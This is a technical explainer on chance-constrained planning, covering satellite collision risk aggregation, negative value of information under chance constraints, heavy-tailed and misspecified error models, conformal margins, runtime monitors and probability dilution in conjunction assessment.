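Satellite operators face a long series of close approaches to other objects, each with a small estimated probability of collision. *Issues with Satellite Collision Risk Aggregation*, by Morris, Hejduk and Newman, examines the usual way of combining these probabilities into an *aggregate collision probability*, the probability of at least one collision. The formula is the same as the one for the aggregate risk of many language model queries, with each encounter's collision probability in place of a query's elicitation probability.

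The Hubble Space Telescope's total collision probability for 2021 to 2024 was about 1.2%. Hubble can't maneuver, but Morris and colleagues calculated how much the total would fall if it could and followed NASA's practice of avoiding any encounter with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000. Using the data available a day before each encounter, the reduction was only 32%. Almost all of the remaining risk came from encounters that were individually below the threshold.

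Small residual risks also add up across satellites. The weather satellite NOAA 20 had an aggregate collision risk of about 0.14% over the same period after simulated maneuvers. If that figure were accurate and collisions were independent, a thousand satellites that each had this risk would have a 75% chance of at least one collision.

The formula assumes that encounters are independent, but this has little effect on Hubble's upper limit. Adding the probabilities gives about 1.21%, and by Boole's inequality the total risk cannot exceed that sum even if the encounters are dependent.

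The individual probabilities are a more serious problem. The standard way to calculate them assumes that, before anyone has tracking data, the other object is equally likely to pass at any point, near or far. Morris and colleagues consider this a reasonable way to express ignorance, but they point out that objects may not pass at all points equally often. Hubble's 1.2% is therefore best understood as a degree of belief, not as evidence that 12 in 1,000 such telescopes would be hit.

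Morris and colleagues compared the aggregate with a *flux model*, which estimates collision rates by treating debris somewhat like molecules in a gas. The two roughly agreed for NOAA 20, but the aggregate was much higher for another satellite, ICESat-2. At least one of the methods must be inaccurate for ICESat-2. They had expected any error in the aggregate to make it too low, because its starting assumption gives almost all the weight to misses. They also tried replacing that assumption with a distribution fitted to Hubble's past encounters, but the fit was so poor that they suspected a mistake in their implementation.

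They advise interpreting the aggregate with care and separately estimating what share of collisions the maneuvers prevent. For that estimate, they assume that a direct hit is coming and calculate how often the tracking data would put its estimated probability above the maneuver threshold. The result depends on the measurement errors but not on where objects usually pass.

| Satellite | Reduction in aggregate probability | Estimated share of collisions prevented |
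|---|---|---|
| Terra | 91% | 71% |
| Fermi | 46% | 39% |
| NOAA 20 | 67% | 70% |

These shares cover only tracked objects and assume that every maneuver works. An operator can combine them with a separate estimate of the collision risk without maneuvers. For example, if that risk is 1% and maneuvers prevent 70% of collisions, the remaining risk is 0.3%.

Morris and colleagues also discuss a rule that calls for a maneuver unless the tracking data are sufficiently inconsistent with a collision. The designer can set the share of missed collisions directly. A setting of 1 in 10,000 would detect 99.99% of collisions with tracked objects, but a preliminary NASA analysis suggests it would require about eight times as many maneuvers. Morris and colleagues think a known detection rate could be worth substantially more maneuvers, especially for large constellations of satellites that maneuver autonomously.

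## Can more information leave a chance-constrained planner worse off?

The *value of information* is how much better a planner can expect to do if it learns something before choosing. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is this value when the planner learns the uncertain facts exactly. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* explains that EVPI is the most anyone should pay for a survey of those facts. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is the value of imperfect information, such as a small sample or an unreliable forecast. EVPI and EVSI are never negative for a planner that maximizes expected utility, but they can be under a chance constraint.

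Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, gives the standard formulas. If $u(a,\theta)$ is the utility of plan $a$ when the uncertain facts are $\theta$, then

$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

The first term is for a planner that learns $\theta$ and then picks the best plan, and the second is for one that has to pick first. Whatever $\theta$ turns out to be, the best plan for it is at least as good as any plan picked in advance, so the first term can't be smaller. The same holds for an imperfect forecast, because a planner that gains nothing from it can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. (Collecting the information may still cost more than it is worth.)

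### A forecast with a negative value

Suppose plan A costs 10 and fails in 4% of cases, while plan B costs 20 and never fails. The planner minimizes expected cost and must keep the probability of failure at or below 5%. Without a forecast, A meets the limit, so the planner chooses it.

Suppose a free and perfect forecast tells the planner in advance whether A will fail. In 96% of cases, the planner learns that A will work and takes it. In the other 4%, the probability that A fails rises to 100%, which exceeds the limit, so the planner has to take B. The expected cost is $0.96 \times 10 + 0.04 \times 20 = 10.4$. By the planner's objective, the forecast is worth −0.4, even though it prevents every failure.

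The proof for expected utility doesn't apply because the planner can't ignore what it has learned. The limit permits A before the forecast but forbids it after a bad forecast.

The result also depends on leaving failures out of the objective. If the planner replaces the limit with a penalty $c$ for each failure, the forecast is worth $0.04(c-10)$ for any penalty between 10 and 250. With a penalty of 100, the expected cost falls from 14 to 10.4. The forecast adds 0.4 to average spending and prevents a failure 4% of the time, or 10 per failure prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is, which the 5% limit doesn't measure.

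The limit also makes the forecast's value jump at the cutoff. If A fails in exactly 5% of cases, the forecast is worth −0.5. If A fails slightly more often, a planner without the forecast has to take B, so the forecast is worth about 9.5.

### Blau's dilemma and the whole decision rule

Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, presented an example of this kind, in which sample information has negative value and perfect information is worse still ($0 > \text{EVSI} > \text{EVPI}$). The same ordering can occur with plans A and B. Suppose an imperfect forecast detects half of the failures and gives no false alarms. It warns the planner in 2% of cases. In the other 98%, A's probability of failure is about 2%, so the planner chooses A. The expected cost is 10.2, and the forecast is worth −0.2, compared with −0.4 for the perfect one.

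Charnes and Cooper, who had introduced chance constraints in the 1950s, replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They complained that Blau hinted at philosophical objections without developing them. The complaint may be fair, but the negative values don't depend on those objections.

The main reply to the dilemma is that Blau applied the limit at the wrong point. Charnes and Cooper originally defined their method as a way of choosing decision rules, which state in advance how to respond to whatever happens. On this reading, the planner chooses a rule before the forecast arrives, and the 5% limit applies to the rule as a whole. *Admissible Decision Rules for the E-Model of Chance-Constrained Programming*, which came out a few years before Blau's paper, had already discussed several interpretations of the probability in a chance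 constraint and how earlier observations affect later constraints.

The reply works in the example. The rule "take A whatever the forecast" fails in 4% of cases, so it meets the limit, and it costs 10. The forecast is then worth zero instead of −0.4. In general, free information can't have a negative value under this reading, because a rule that ignores the forecast has the same cost and the same probability of failure as the plan the planner would have chosen without it.

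However, the planner now takes A in the 4% of cases where it knows A will fail, even though B is available, to save 10. The vehicle in the previous section drove on after a gust despite an 80% risk of collision, and here the failure is certain. If A failed in 10% of cases, the best rule would use the forecast to avoid half of the failures and allow the rest. That would cost 10.5 on average, compared with 11 for avoiding them all.

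This is acceptable for some harms. A shop that aims to have a product in stock 95% of the time may reasonably skip an expensive emergency delivery even when it knows it will run out. Accepting a known failure is much harder to defend if the failure injures someone.

Bordley and Pollock (2008), in *A Decision Analytic Approach to Reliability-Based Design Optimization*, raise a legal version of this concern, although their example has no forecast. If one design just meets the limit and another costs a penny more and never fails, a chance-constrained planner always picks the cheaper one. They point out that a court could hold the company liable for an injury that the extra penny would have prevented. The company would presumably be in an even worse position if it had also known which units would fail.

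### Can a utility function stand in for the limit?

In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) compared chance constraints with *recourse models*, which include the cost of correcting a failure. They distinguished mathematical from economic equivalence and concluded that chance-constrained programming is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". They also found little evidence that people applied it with the necessary care.

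The example shows that two models can yield the same plan but different values for information. Suppose correcting a failure of A costs 30. The expected cost of A is then 11.2, so A is optimal in a recourse model, as it is for a planner with a 5% limit. But in the recourse model, the perfect forecast reduces the expected cost to 10.4, so it is worth 0.8. If the correction costs 300 instead, B becomes optimal in the recourse model, while the planner with the limit still chooses A.

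*Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* (Charnes and Cooper, 1983) argued that the critics had made an error in analyzing their own "very simple artificial example". *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* (Hogan, Morris and Thompson, 1984) answered that the issue was tangential and left the critics' conclusions unchanged. An error in one example would not settle the general question. The comparison above, for instance, requires only that the correction has a cost and that the limit doesn't depend on it.

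Another defense would be to find a utility function that leads to the same choices as the chance constraint. The planner could then calculate the value of information in the usual way, and it would never be negative. Jagannathan (1985), in *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models*, considered a planner that doesn't know a parameter of the probability distribution but can observe a sample before deciding. He derived formulas for the expected value of sample information (EVSI) in recourse models and obtained similar results for chance-constrained ones.

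LaValle argued in *On the "Bayesability" of chance-constrained programming problems* (1986) that no such utility function exists for a planner that chooses among finitely many plans, if a plan with the best objective value can violate the constraint. Nearly every problem of interest meets this condition, since the planner wouldn't need the constraint otherwise.

Suppose plan A costs 10 and fails in 10% of cases, while plan B costs 20 and never fails. A 5% limit on failure rules out A, so the planner takes B. Tossing a coin to choose between them has a 5% probability of failure and an expected cost of 15, so a planner that applies its limit before the toss prefers the coin to B, and B to A. No expected-utility maximizer could have these preferences, because the expected utility of the toss is halfway between those of A and B and can't be higher than both. Bordley and Pollock list such randomized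 solutions as another objection to chance constraints. As with the forecast, the result depends on when the limit is applied. If the coin selects A, the planner faces a 10% risk, and a limit applied after the toss would rule A out.

LaValle's *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) concluded that Jagannathan's utility problem was not equivalent to the chance-constrained one, so its normal behavior didn't refute Blau. Jagannathan's *Response* offered a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function had to be linear in one of its arguments. The coin-toss example doesn't depend on that claim. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* (1987) then used one of Jagannathan's numerical examples to show how hard it is to explain the value of information under a chance constraint.

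The critics were right that one can't treat a chance constraint as another form of utility function. The defenders could still avoid a negative value of information by applying the limit to the whole decision rule, but then they have to accept failures that the planner can predict.

Bordley and Pollock propose dropping the limit and instead maximizing the probability of both satisfying all the constraints and meeting an uncertain target for the objective, such as a budget that isn't known exactly. Suppose the budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A again fails in 4% of cases. It is within the budget with probability 90%, and B is with probability 80%. If the budget and the failures are independent, A succeeds with probability $0.96 \times 0.9 = 86.4\%$, so the planner prefers it to B. With the perfect forecast, the probability of success rises to 89.6%.

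The forecast therefore has positive value, as Bordley and Pollock's argument implies. The designer has to specify a distribution for the target instead of a limit. Bordley and Pollock think many engineers would find this easier than specifying a utility function. However, the method doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate.

They also consider someone who thinks that any chance of failure is infinitely worse than none. Such a person should permit only plans that never fail. They note that this is usually impossible or too expensive, but setting the limit on failure probability to zero does avoid the dilemma. A plan that never fails is still safe after any forecast, so the planner can always keep it. In the example, the planner would have to take B without a forecast, and a perfect forecast would save it 9.6.

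### Planning with sensors

A robot with sensors receives new information throughout a trip, so its designer has to decide whether to reapply the limit after each observation. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) analyzes an example by Haviv in which reapplying the limit loosens the constraint.

In Haviv's example, a system may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. It has a 50% chance of ending up in a region where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, whatever the planner does. Otherwise, the planner can choose to earn $10 per step with few visits to bad states, or $20 per step with 10% of the time in them. Calculated from the start, the $20 option averages 15%, which is over the limit. But if the planner reapplies the limit after learning that it has avoided the first region, the $20 option meets it.

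Chong and colleagues calculate that if the original limit still covered both regions, the limit remaining at that point would be 5%, which rules out the $20 option. They acknowledge the legitimate objection that the choice then depends on bad luck the planner already knows it has escaped. They also warn that a limit carried over this way can become unreasonably loose after an unlikely event, as it did after the gust. In the example with A and B, a bad forecast has a probability of 4% and the rest of the rule never fails, so the limit remaining after a bad forecast is $5\%/4\% = 125\%$, which doesn't restrict the planner.

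The choice between these approaches was still open in later work. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* (2022) is about robots that can't observe their state directly. They keep a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible states, and update it after every observation. The paper applies the chance constraint at the same level at every belief the robot might reach while it still has decisions to make, but notes that it is an open question how to set the level at each depth of the search. With the same limit before and after the forecast, planning for A and B would again cost 10.4 instead of 10.

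### Can a planner gain by not looking?

If the planner can choose whether to use a sensor, and its limit on failure probability applies again after the reading, it may lower its expected cost by leaving the sensor off. In the original example, it would accept up to 0.4 in extra cost to avoid the perfect forecast. The table shows expected costs and failure rates for sensors that detect different shares of A's failures and never give a false alarm.

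| Share of failures detected | Cost if A fails in 4% of cases | Failures | Cost if A fails in 10% of cases | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4% | 20 | 0% |
| Half | 10.2 | 2% | 20 | 0% |
| 60% | 10.24 | 1.6% | 10.6 | 4% |
| All | 10.4 | 0% | 11 | 0% |

When A fails in 10% of cases, the planner does better with a sensor than without one, but it chooses a sensor that detects 60% of failures over a perfect one. With the weaker sensor, A's risk when there is no warning falls just enough to meet the 5% limit, and the planner saves money by letting the undetected failures happen. A sensor that detects only half of the failures is useless, because A's risk when there is no warning is still slightly above 5%.

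This incentive exists only if the planner controls what it observes. A robot whose cameras are always on can't avoid a bad forecast, but one that has to stop and scan can skip the scan. Applying the limit to the whole rule would remove the reason to skip it, although the robot might then ignore what it found. The designer could instead require the robot to use any sensor that costs nothing, or include a penalty for failures when it decides whether to scan. (A later section covers a related problem with satellites, where greater uncertainty can lower a computed collision probability.)

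## What happens when the assumed probabilities are wrong?

A planner with a 1% limit on collisions keeps its calculated collision probability at or below 1%. The actual probability depends on the true distribution of errors, which may differ from the assumed one. If large errors are more common than assumed, a plan can meet the limit in the planner's calculations and still lead to collisions in far more than 1% of cases.

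### Why planners assume Gaussian errors

Planners assume Gaussian errors mainly for convenience. A vehicle's position error is usually the sum of many smaller errors from sources such as gusts and wheel slip, and the planner needs the distribution of that sum. Ying, Löfberg and Hansson point out in *A characteristic function framework for chance constraint programming* (2026) that only a few families of distributions, including the Gaussian, keep their shape when added together. For example, two independent Gaussian errors with standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.4 m add up to a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 m. For most other distributions, the sum has no simple formula.

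The Kalman filter, a standard method for combining a robot's predicted position with noisy measurements, relies on the same property. If the robot's motion is linear and all errors are Gaussian, the filter's estimate is also Gaussian, so a mean and a covariance (the spread in each direction and how errors in different directions are related) describe it completely. The multi-robot planner by Theurkauf and colleagues uses a Kalman filter for each robot. This lets it predict how uncertain each robot's position will be at every step and check the whole plan before any robot moves. The planner also assumes that the robots' errors are independent of each other.

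The assumption that errors are Gaussian has some justification, since the sum of many small independent errors is approximately Gaussian. But the approximation is usually best near the middle of the distribution, and a chance constraint depends on the tail.

### How much depends on the tail?

The Gaussian safety margin is the standard deviation times a quantile, as explained earlier. A planner that knows only the mean and standard deviation $\sigma$ of an error $e$ can use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution. If the mean is zero, it gives

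$$\Pr[e \ge m\sigma] \le \frac{1}{1+m^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to the limit $\delta$ gives $m = \sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. The table compares the two margins in standard deviations. The last column shows how often an error would exceed the Gaussian margin if it followed Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed distribution, scaled to the same standard deviation.

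| Limit | Gaussian margin | Margin valid for every distribution | Violation rate of the Gaussian margin with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 9.95 | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 31.6 | 0.64% |
| One in a million | 4.75 | About 1,000 | 0.19% |

The smaller the limit, the more the margin depends on the assumed shape of the tail. Heavy tails raise the violation rate by less than half at a limit of 1%, but by a factor of about 1,900 at a limit of one in a million. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m, the margin for the one-in-a-million limit is 0.475 m with Gaussian errors, about 6 m with the heavy-tailed errors, and 100 m with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

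Ordinary testing can't show which shape is right. If the errors are Gaussian, about 100 of 10,000 measurements will fall beyond the 1% margin, but there is a 99% chance that none will fall beyond the one-in-a-million margin.

Most planners have some protection against wrong probabilities because they don't use their whole risk budget. In the pedestrian simulations described earlier, the planner with a 5% limit used between a fifth and a half of its budget. With that much slack, a planner with a 1% limit could stay within its limit despite the heavier tail. A planner with a 0.1% limit would need to use less than a sixth of its budget to do the same, and at a limit of one in a million, the slack would make almost no difference.

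### Distinct futures and related errors

A single Gaussian also fits badly when there are several distinct possibilities. Suppose an oncoming car stays in its lane 95% of the time and swerves 3 m to the side 5% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m in either case. A Gaussian with the same overall mean and variance is centered 0.15 m from the middle of the lane and has a standard deviation of 0.66 m. A margin chosen to give a 1% violation rate under this Gaussian ends 1.69 m from the middle of the lane. Every swerve goes beyond it, so the true violation rate is 5%.

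*Chance-Constrained Trajectory Planning with Multimodal Environmental Uncertainty* (2025) models such cases with a mixture of Gaussians, one for each possible future. The paper shows that a planner can still convert the chance constraint into a deterministic problem, given the mean and covariance of each Gaussian. In the example, a mixture gives a 1% margin of 3.08 m. The designer still has to know that a swerve is possible and roughly how likely it is.

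Errors at different times can also be correlated. In the earlier example of ten independent errors of 0.1 m each, the margin for a 0.1% limit was 0.98 m. If each error has the distribution the controller assumed but every pair has a correlation of 0.2, the combined standard deviation rises from 0.316 m to 0.53 m, and the vehicle exceeds that margin 3.2% of the time.

When software estimates a position from camera images, the error generally depends on the position itself, as Ao, Köhler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Sub-Gaussian Noise*. The errors therefore don't all come from the same distribution, and error data from one place may be misleading in another.

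### Guarding against a whole set of distributions

A *distributionally robust* chance constraint requires a plan to meet the limit for every distribution in a chosen group, called the ambiguity set. If $\mathcal{P}$ is that set, the constraint is

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \Pr_P[\text{violation}] \le \delta.$$

Cantelli's margin is one example, where the set contains every distribution with a given mean and variance. That set is so large that the margins are often impractical.

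A narrower choice is a *Wasserstein ball*, which contains all distributions within a certain distance of the recorded data. The distance between two distributions is how far probability must be moved, on average, to turn one into the other. With a radius of 1 mm, the worst distribution in the ball could have 1% of its probability moved by 10 cm, 0.1% by a meter, or a millionth by a kilometer. A radius that is harmless for a limit of 1% can therefore make a very small limit impossible to satisfy.

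Many controllers that use Wasserstein balls limit the conditional value at risk (CVaR) rather than the probability of violation, which makes the computation easier but the controller more cautious. *Provably Safe Motion Planning Under Unknown Disturbances* (2026) instead calculates the exact worst-case collision probability over the ball.

The guarantee holds only if the true distribution is inside the ball, which depends on the radius and the amount of data. Zhong and colleagues tested this with a disturbance that was equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The correct margin by their CVaR method was 0.09. With a radius of 0.0001, ten samples gave a margin of 0.088, but five samples gave only 0.008. With a radius of 0.01, the margin was 0.1 for any number of samples, so the controller planned for the largest possible disturbance.

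### Sub-Gaussian bounds and known distributions

A designer may not know the exact distribution but may be confident that its tails aren't heavy. An error with mean zero is *sub-Gaussian* if, for some $\sigma$ and every number $s$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{s\,e}\right] \le e^{\sigma^2 s^2/2},$$

where the first $e$ on the left is the base of the exponential and the one in the exponent is the error. Roughly, large errors have to become rarer at least as fast as with a Gaussian of standard deviation $\sigma$. The margin is then $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}$, or 3.03, 3.72 and 5.26 times $\sigma$ for the three limits in the table. This is only slightly more than the Gaussian margin, although $\sigma$ can be larger than the actual standard deviation.

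Every error with a known maximum size is sub-Gaussian, and so are errors whose distribution changes from place to place, as long as the same $\sigma$ covers them all. If each error is at most 0.5 m, the designer can set $\sigma$ to 0.5 m. This doesn't help with a single error, because the 1% margin would be 1.5 m, which is more than the largest possible error. But if 100 such errors accumulate, the sub-Gaussian margin is about 15 m, while the worst case is 50 m.

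The method by Ao and colleagues doesn't require the errors to be independent, but it does require each disturbance to average zero whatever happened before. A steady crosswind that the model leaves out would break this condition.

Characteristic-function methods apply when the designer does know the distribution of each variable but the distribution of their sum has no simple formula. The characteristic function of a random variable $X$ is the average of $e^{itX}$ for each real number $t$, where $i$ is the imaginary unit. For a sum of independent variables, the planner multiplies their characteristic functions and then uses a numerical integral to convert the product back into a probability. This also works for mixtures. If ten disturbances each have three possible modes, the planner evaluates 30 terms instead of $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ combinations.

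Ying and colleagues demonstrated this on three connected reservoirs with random rainfall. They modeled the rainfall with an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail than a Gaussian. If they had used a Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation, a margin calculated to be exceeded 5% of the time would be exceeded by one hour's rain 7.1% of the time. With the probabilities of flooding and low water each limited to 5%, the controller kept all three lakes within bounds during a simulated day. They ran only one simulation, which is not enough to estimate how often violations would occur. The calculated probability is accurate only if the rainfall follows the assumed distribution and is independent from hour to hour.

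### Setting the margin from recorded trips

*Conformal prediction* does not require a description of the distribution. The controller by Vogel and colleagues uses it to keep a vehicle's deviation within a margin for a whole trip. With 500 recorded trips and a limit of 10%, it works as follows.

1. For each recorded trip, find the largest deviation at any step, relative to the typical spread at that step.
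2. Sort the 500 results from smallest to largest.
3. Use the 451st as the margin for the next trip.

If the next trip happens under the same conditions, its largest deviation is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 501, so it falls within the margin with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. The errors can have heavy tails or several modes, and errors within a trip can depend on each other, but the trips must be independent and come from the same distribution.

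The margins are also much smaller than those based on variance alone. For the two-dimensional error over 120 steps in their example, combining Chebyshev's and Boole's inequalities requires a margin of 49 standard deviations at each step. If the errors were Gaussian, about 3.8 would be enough.

However, the guarantee holds on average over possible sets of recordings. A particular set of 500 trips typically gives a probability between about 87% and 93%. Designers can get a guarantee for nearly every set of recordings by choosing a larger margin.

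Very small limits require a lot of data. With 500 trips, the method can't guarantee a limit below about 0.2%, because even the largest recorded deviation may be too small. A limit of one in a million would require 999,999 recorded trips.

### Promised and achieved violation rates

Vogel and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated inverted pendulum, with a limit of 10% on the chance of any violation over 100 steps. The disturbances came from a mixture of two Gaussians, and the measurement errors from a distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In 1,000 runs, the deviations stayed within the margin 92.3% of the time, close to the required 90%. The pendulum stayed within its constraints more often, 99% of the time, because the target position was some distance from the constraints and many large deviations did not violate them.

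Teutsch and Leibold tested a sub-Gaussian method with a 10% limit on the probability of a violation at each step. Their controller learned the system's behavior from 100 recorded steps and allowed for errors in the learned model. It had no violations in 1,000 runs of 30 steps, and its average cost was 2.29% higher than that of a controller with exact knowledge. A version that treated its estimates as exact had slightly lower costs but exceeded the 10% limit at some steps. The disturbances were Gaussian, so the violations came from errors in the learned model, not from an unexpected tail.

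In both tests, the conditions during use matched those the designers had planned for. Other experiments changed them.

*BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) applies a conformal limit to robots controlled by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and instructions into movements. The calibration covered noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20. The median violation rate was 4.4% at a noise level of 0.20, 8.7% at 0.25, where the guarantee no longer held, and 11.2% at 0.30. The guarantee still held under several other changes, including a switch to unfamiliar objects.

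*Contextual Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Programs* (2026) raised the average demand and its variability in a supply problem after the plans were complete. Violations increased for every method, but a distributionally robust method had the fewest at every level tested. Changing how often different circumstances occurred, but not the demand in each, had a smaller effect.

In a third test, *Distributionally Robust Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Home Energy Management* (2026) simulates a house that has to charge an electric car before the car leaves. The car's median departure moved 2.6 hours earlier, its return moved five hours later, and its trips became about three times as long. The distance between the new distribution and the data was about 26 times the radius of the ambiguity set. Missed departures under a standard MPC controller rose from 5 to 14, while the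 robust controller had at most one day with a violation. But so did every other controller that had met its constraints under normal conditions, so the robust constraint may not be the reason. It did limit the increase in annual cost to 7.0%, compared with 8.7% without it.

*Statistical Contraction for Chance-Constrained Trajectory Optimization of Non-Gaussian Stochastic Systems* (2026) accounts for the difference between calibration and use in its guarantee, but the designer has to assume a maximum for that difference. The method stayed within its limits in simulation and on hardware. The difference was minimal in both cases, and the method's slight excess caution covered it.

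### Events missing from the model

An *unmodeled event* is one that the system's model leaves out and therefore assigns no probability. A distributionally robust constraint on wind gusts covers stronger gusts than those in the data, but not a wheel falling off. Conformal prediction accounts for any event that affected the recorded trips, even if nobody identified the cause. But an event absent from 500 recorded trips could still happen in up to 0.6% of trips, with 95% confidence.

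Events missing from the planner's model limit how much a stricter chance constraint can reduce risk. Suppose a planner limits the modeled risk of an accident to one in a million per trip, but unmodeled events cause an accident in one trip in 10,000. About 99% of accidents then come from unmodeled events, so tightening the constraint would barely reduce the accident rate.

Many planners check for collisions only at separate time steps, so their models leave out events as ordinary as a vehicle clipping a corner between two steps. *Continuous-Time Gaussian Belief Trees for Motion Planning* (2026) tested such plans between time steps and found that, in the most cramped environment, none satisfied the chance constraint. The paper's own planner models motion continuously, so it accounts for collisions between steps.

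On March 18, 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never predicted her path correctly. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

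The investigators don't describe a chance constraint in Uber's software, so the crash isn't an example of one failing. But adding one wouldn't have solved the problem, because a planner can only limit the risk of paths it predicts. The Board found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticized Uber's safety procedures.

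### Monitors, fallbacks and reserve margins

A runtime monitor checks for signs that the model is wrong. The simplest version compares actual errors with predicted ones. If errors are Gaussian and independent, 1,000 measurements have only about a 0.2% chance of including two or more errors larger than four standard deviations. A vehicle that detects two such errors should therefore slow down or increase its margins.

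*Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens, 2026) proposes checking predicted collision risks against outcomes, which studies of motion planners rarely do. One of its measures, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The score isn't very sensitive to rare events. If the true collision rate is 5%, a planner that predicts 1% scores only about 3% worse than one that predicts 5%. Under log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it scores about 21% worse. Both measures require data with enough collisions, so designers have to calculate them mostly in simulation.

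Serfling and colleagues also warn against overestimating uncertainty. A planner that does so may freeze in a crowd, and an extreme overestimate can make a collision look unlikely, which the next section covers.

A fallback is a simple action, such as braking, that doesn't depend on the planner's predictions. In a trial described in *SentryVLA* (2026), a real robot arm had to reach for an object deliberately placed out of reach. The experimenters chose this setup because causing a real collision would have been unsafe for the hardware. The learned controller, which has no chance constraint, kept moving the arm until the built-in safety system stopped it. The paper adds a monitor for the robot's state and, for this trial, defines a warning zone near the joint limits where such a monitor could react before the safety system does.

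A fallback helps only if it is active and doesn't miss the same hazards as the planner. The Volvo in the Tempe crash had its own emergency braking system, but Uber had disabled it for automated driving. Uber's software also delayed its response to a sudden hazard by one second to avoid braking for false alarms.

Reserve margins are extra distance, time or energy beyond what the model requires. In a stress test of the home-energy controller, a more robust setting more than halved the number of days with a charging violation and raised the cost by 202 New Zealand dollars. Such a reserve can help with unmodeled events that resemble modeled ones, such as a trip that starts earlier than any in the data, but its failure rate for those events can't be calculated. Staying an extra half meter from a wall also doesn't protect a pedestrian who moves when the planner expects her to stay still.

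## Can poor tracking data make a satellite collision look negligible?

Past a certain point, the less a satellite operator knows about where two objects are, the lower the computed probability that they will collide. The probability for a dangerous encounter can then fall below the level at which the operator would act. By contrast, a planner that is less sure of a vehicle's position normally keeps it further from a wall.

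### From a close approach to a decision

NASA (2026) sets out the usual procedure in its handbook of best practices for avoiding collisions in orbit.

1. US Space Command, which maintains the main catalog of tracked objects, moves an imaginary ellipsoid along the satellite's predicted path and lists every object that enters it. It repeats this every eight hours. Operators call these close approaches *conjunctions*.
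2. For each conjunction, analysts estimate how far apart the two objects will be at their closest, and how uncertain both positions are.
3. They calculate the probability of a collision.
4. The operator compares this probability with a threshold at the last point when it can still prepare a maneuver, typically about two days before the closest approach.
5. If the probability is above the threshold, the operator plans a maneuver and submits the new path for another check, in case it leads to other dangerous conjunctions.

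NASA recommends a collision probability of 1 in 10,000 as the threshold for a maneuver and says that the industry has broadly converged on this value, though a more cautious operator might choose 1 in 100,000. The maneuver should reduce the probability to about 3.2 in a million or less. According to NASA's website, its analysts pay attention to any conjunction with a probability above 1 in 10 million. *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability* (Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues, 2025) mentions fixed thresholds between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, and says that operators have given little formal thought to how to set them.

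The collision probability also depends on whose data the analysts use. NASA and the US Department of Defense can get different values for the same close approach, and Newman (2025), in *Excursus on Calculation Differences for Satellite Conjunction Risk Assessment*, considers neither value wrong.

The two objects usually pass each other so quickly that analysts can treat their paths as straight lines, which makes the calculation fairly simple. In the plane perpendicular to the objects' relative motion, analysts combine the two position uncertainties into a single Gaussian distribution and draw a circle whose radius is the sum of the objects' radii. The collision probability is the share of the Gaussian that falls inside the circle.

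### How more uncertainty lowers the probability

Let $R$ be the combined radius, $d$ the estimated miss distance and $s$ the standard deviation of the error, which is the same in both directions in this simplified version. If $R$ is much smaller than $s$, the probability is about the circle's area times the height of the Gaussian there:

$$P \approx \pi R^2 \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi s^2}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)} = \frac{R^2}{2s^2}\,e^{-d^2/(2s^2)}.$$

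As $s$ increases, the exponential grows because a wider Gaussian reaches further out to the circle, but the fraction in front shrinks because the same total probability covers a larger area. Their product rises until $s$ reaches $d/\sqrt{2}$ and then falls.

Suppose $R$ is 10 m and the estimated miss distance is 200 m. With an uncertainty of 50 m, the collision probability is about 7 in a million. It rises to a maximum of about 920 in a million when the uncertainty is 141 m, then falls to 12 in a million when the uncertainty is 2,000 m. With NASA's threshold of 1 in 10,000, the operator would maneuver if the uncertainty were between about 65 m and 690 m. If the uncertainty is above 707 m, the probability stays below the threshold even when the estimated miss distance is zero.

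This effect, called *probability dilution*, occurs because a satellite collision requires the other object to be inside a small circle, and a very wide Gaussian puts almost no probability on any small area. The same could happen to a robot with a very poor estimate of where a small obstacle is. It doesn't happen with a wall, because everything beyond the wall counts as a collision. A vehicle estimated to be 200 m from a wall, with a standard deviation of 2,000 m, has a 46% chance of being past the wall.

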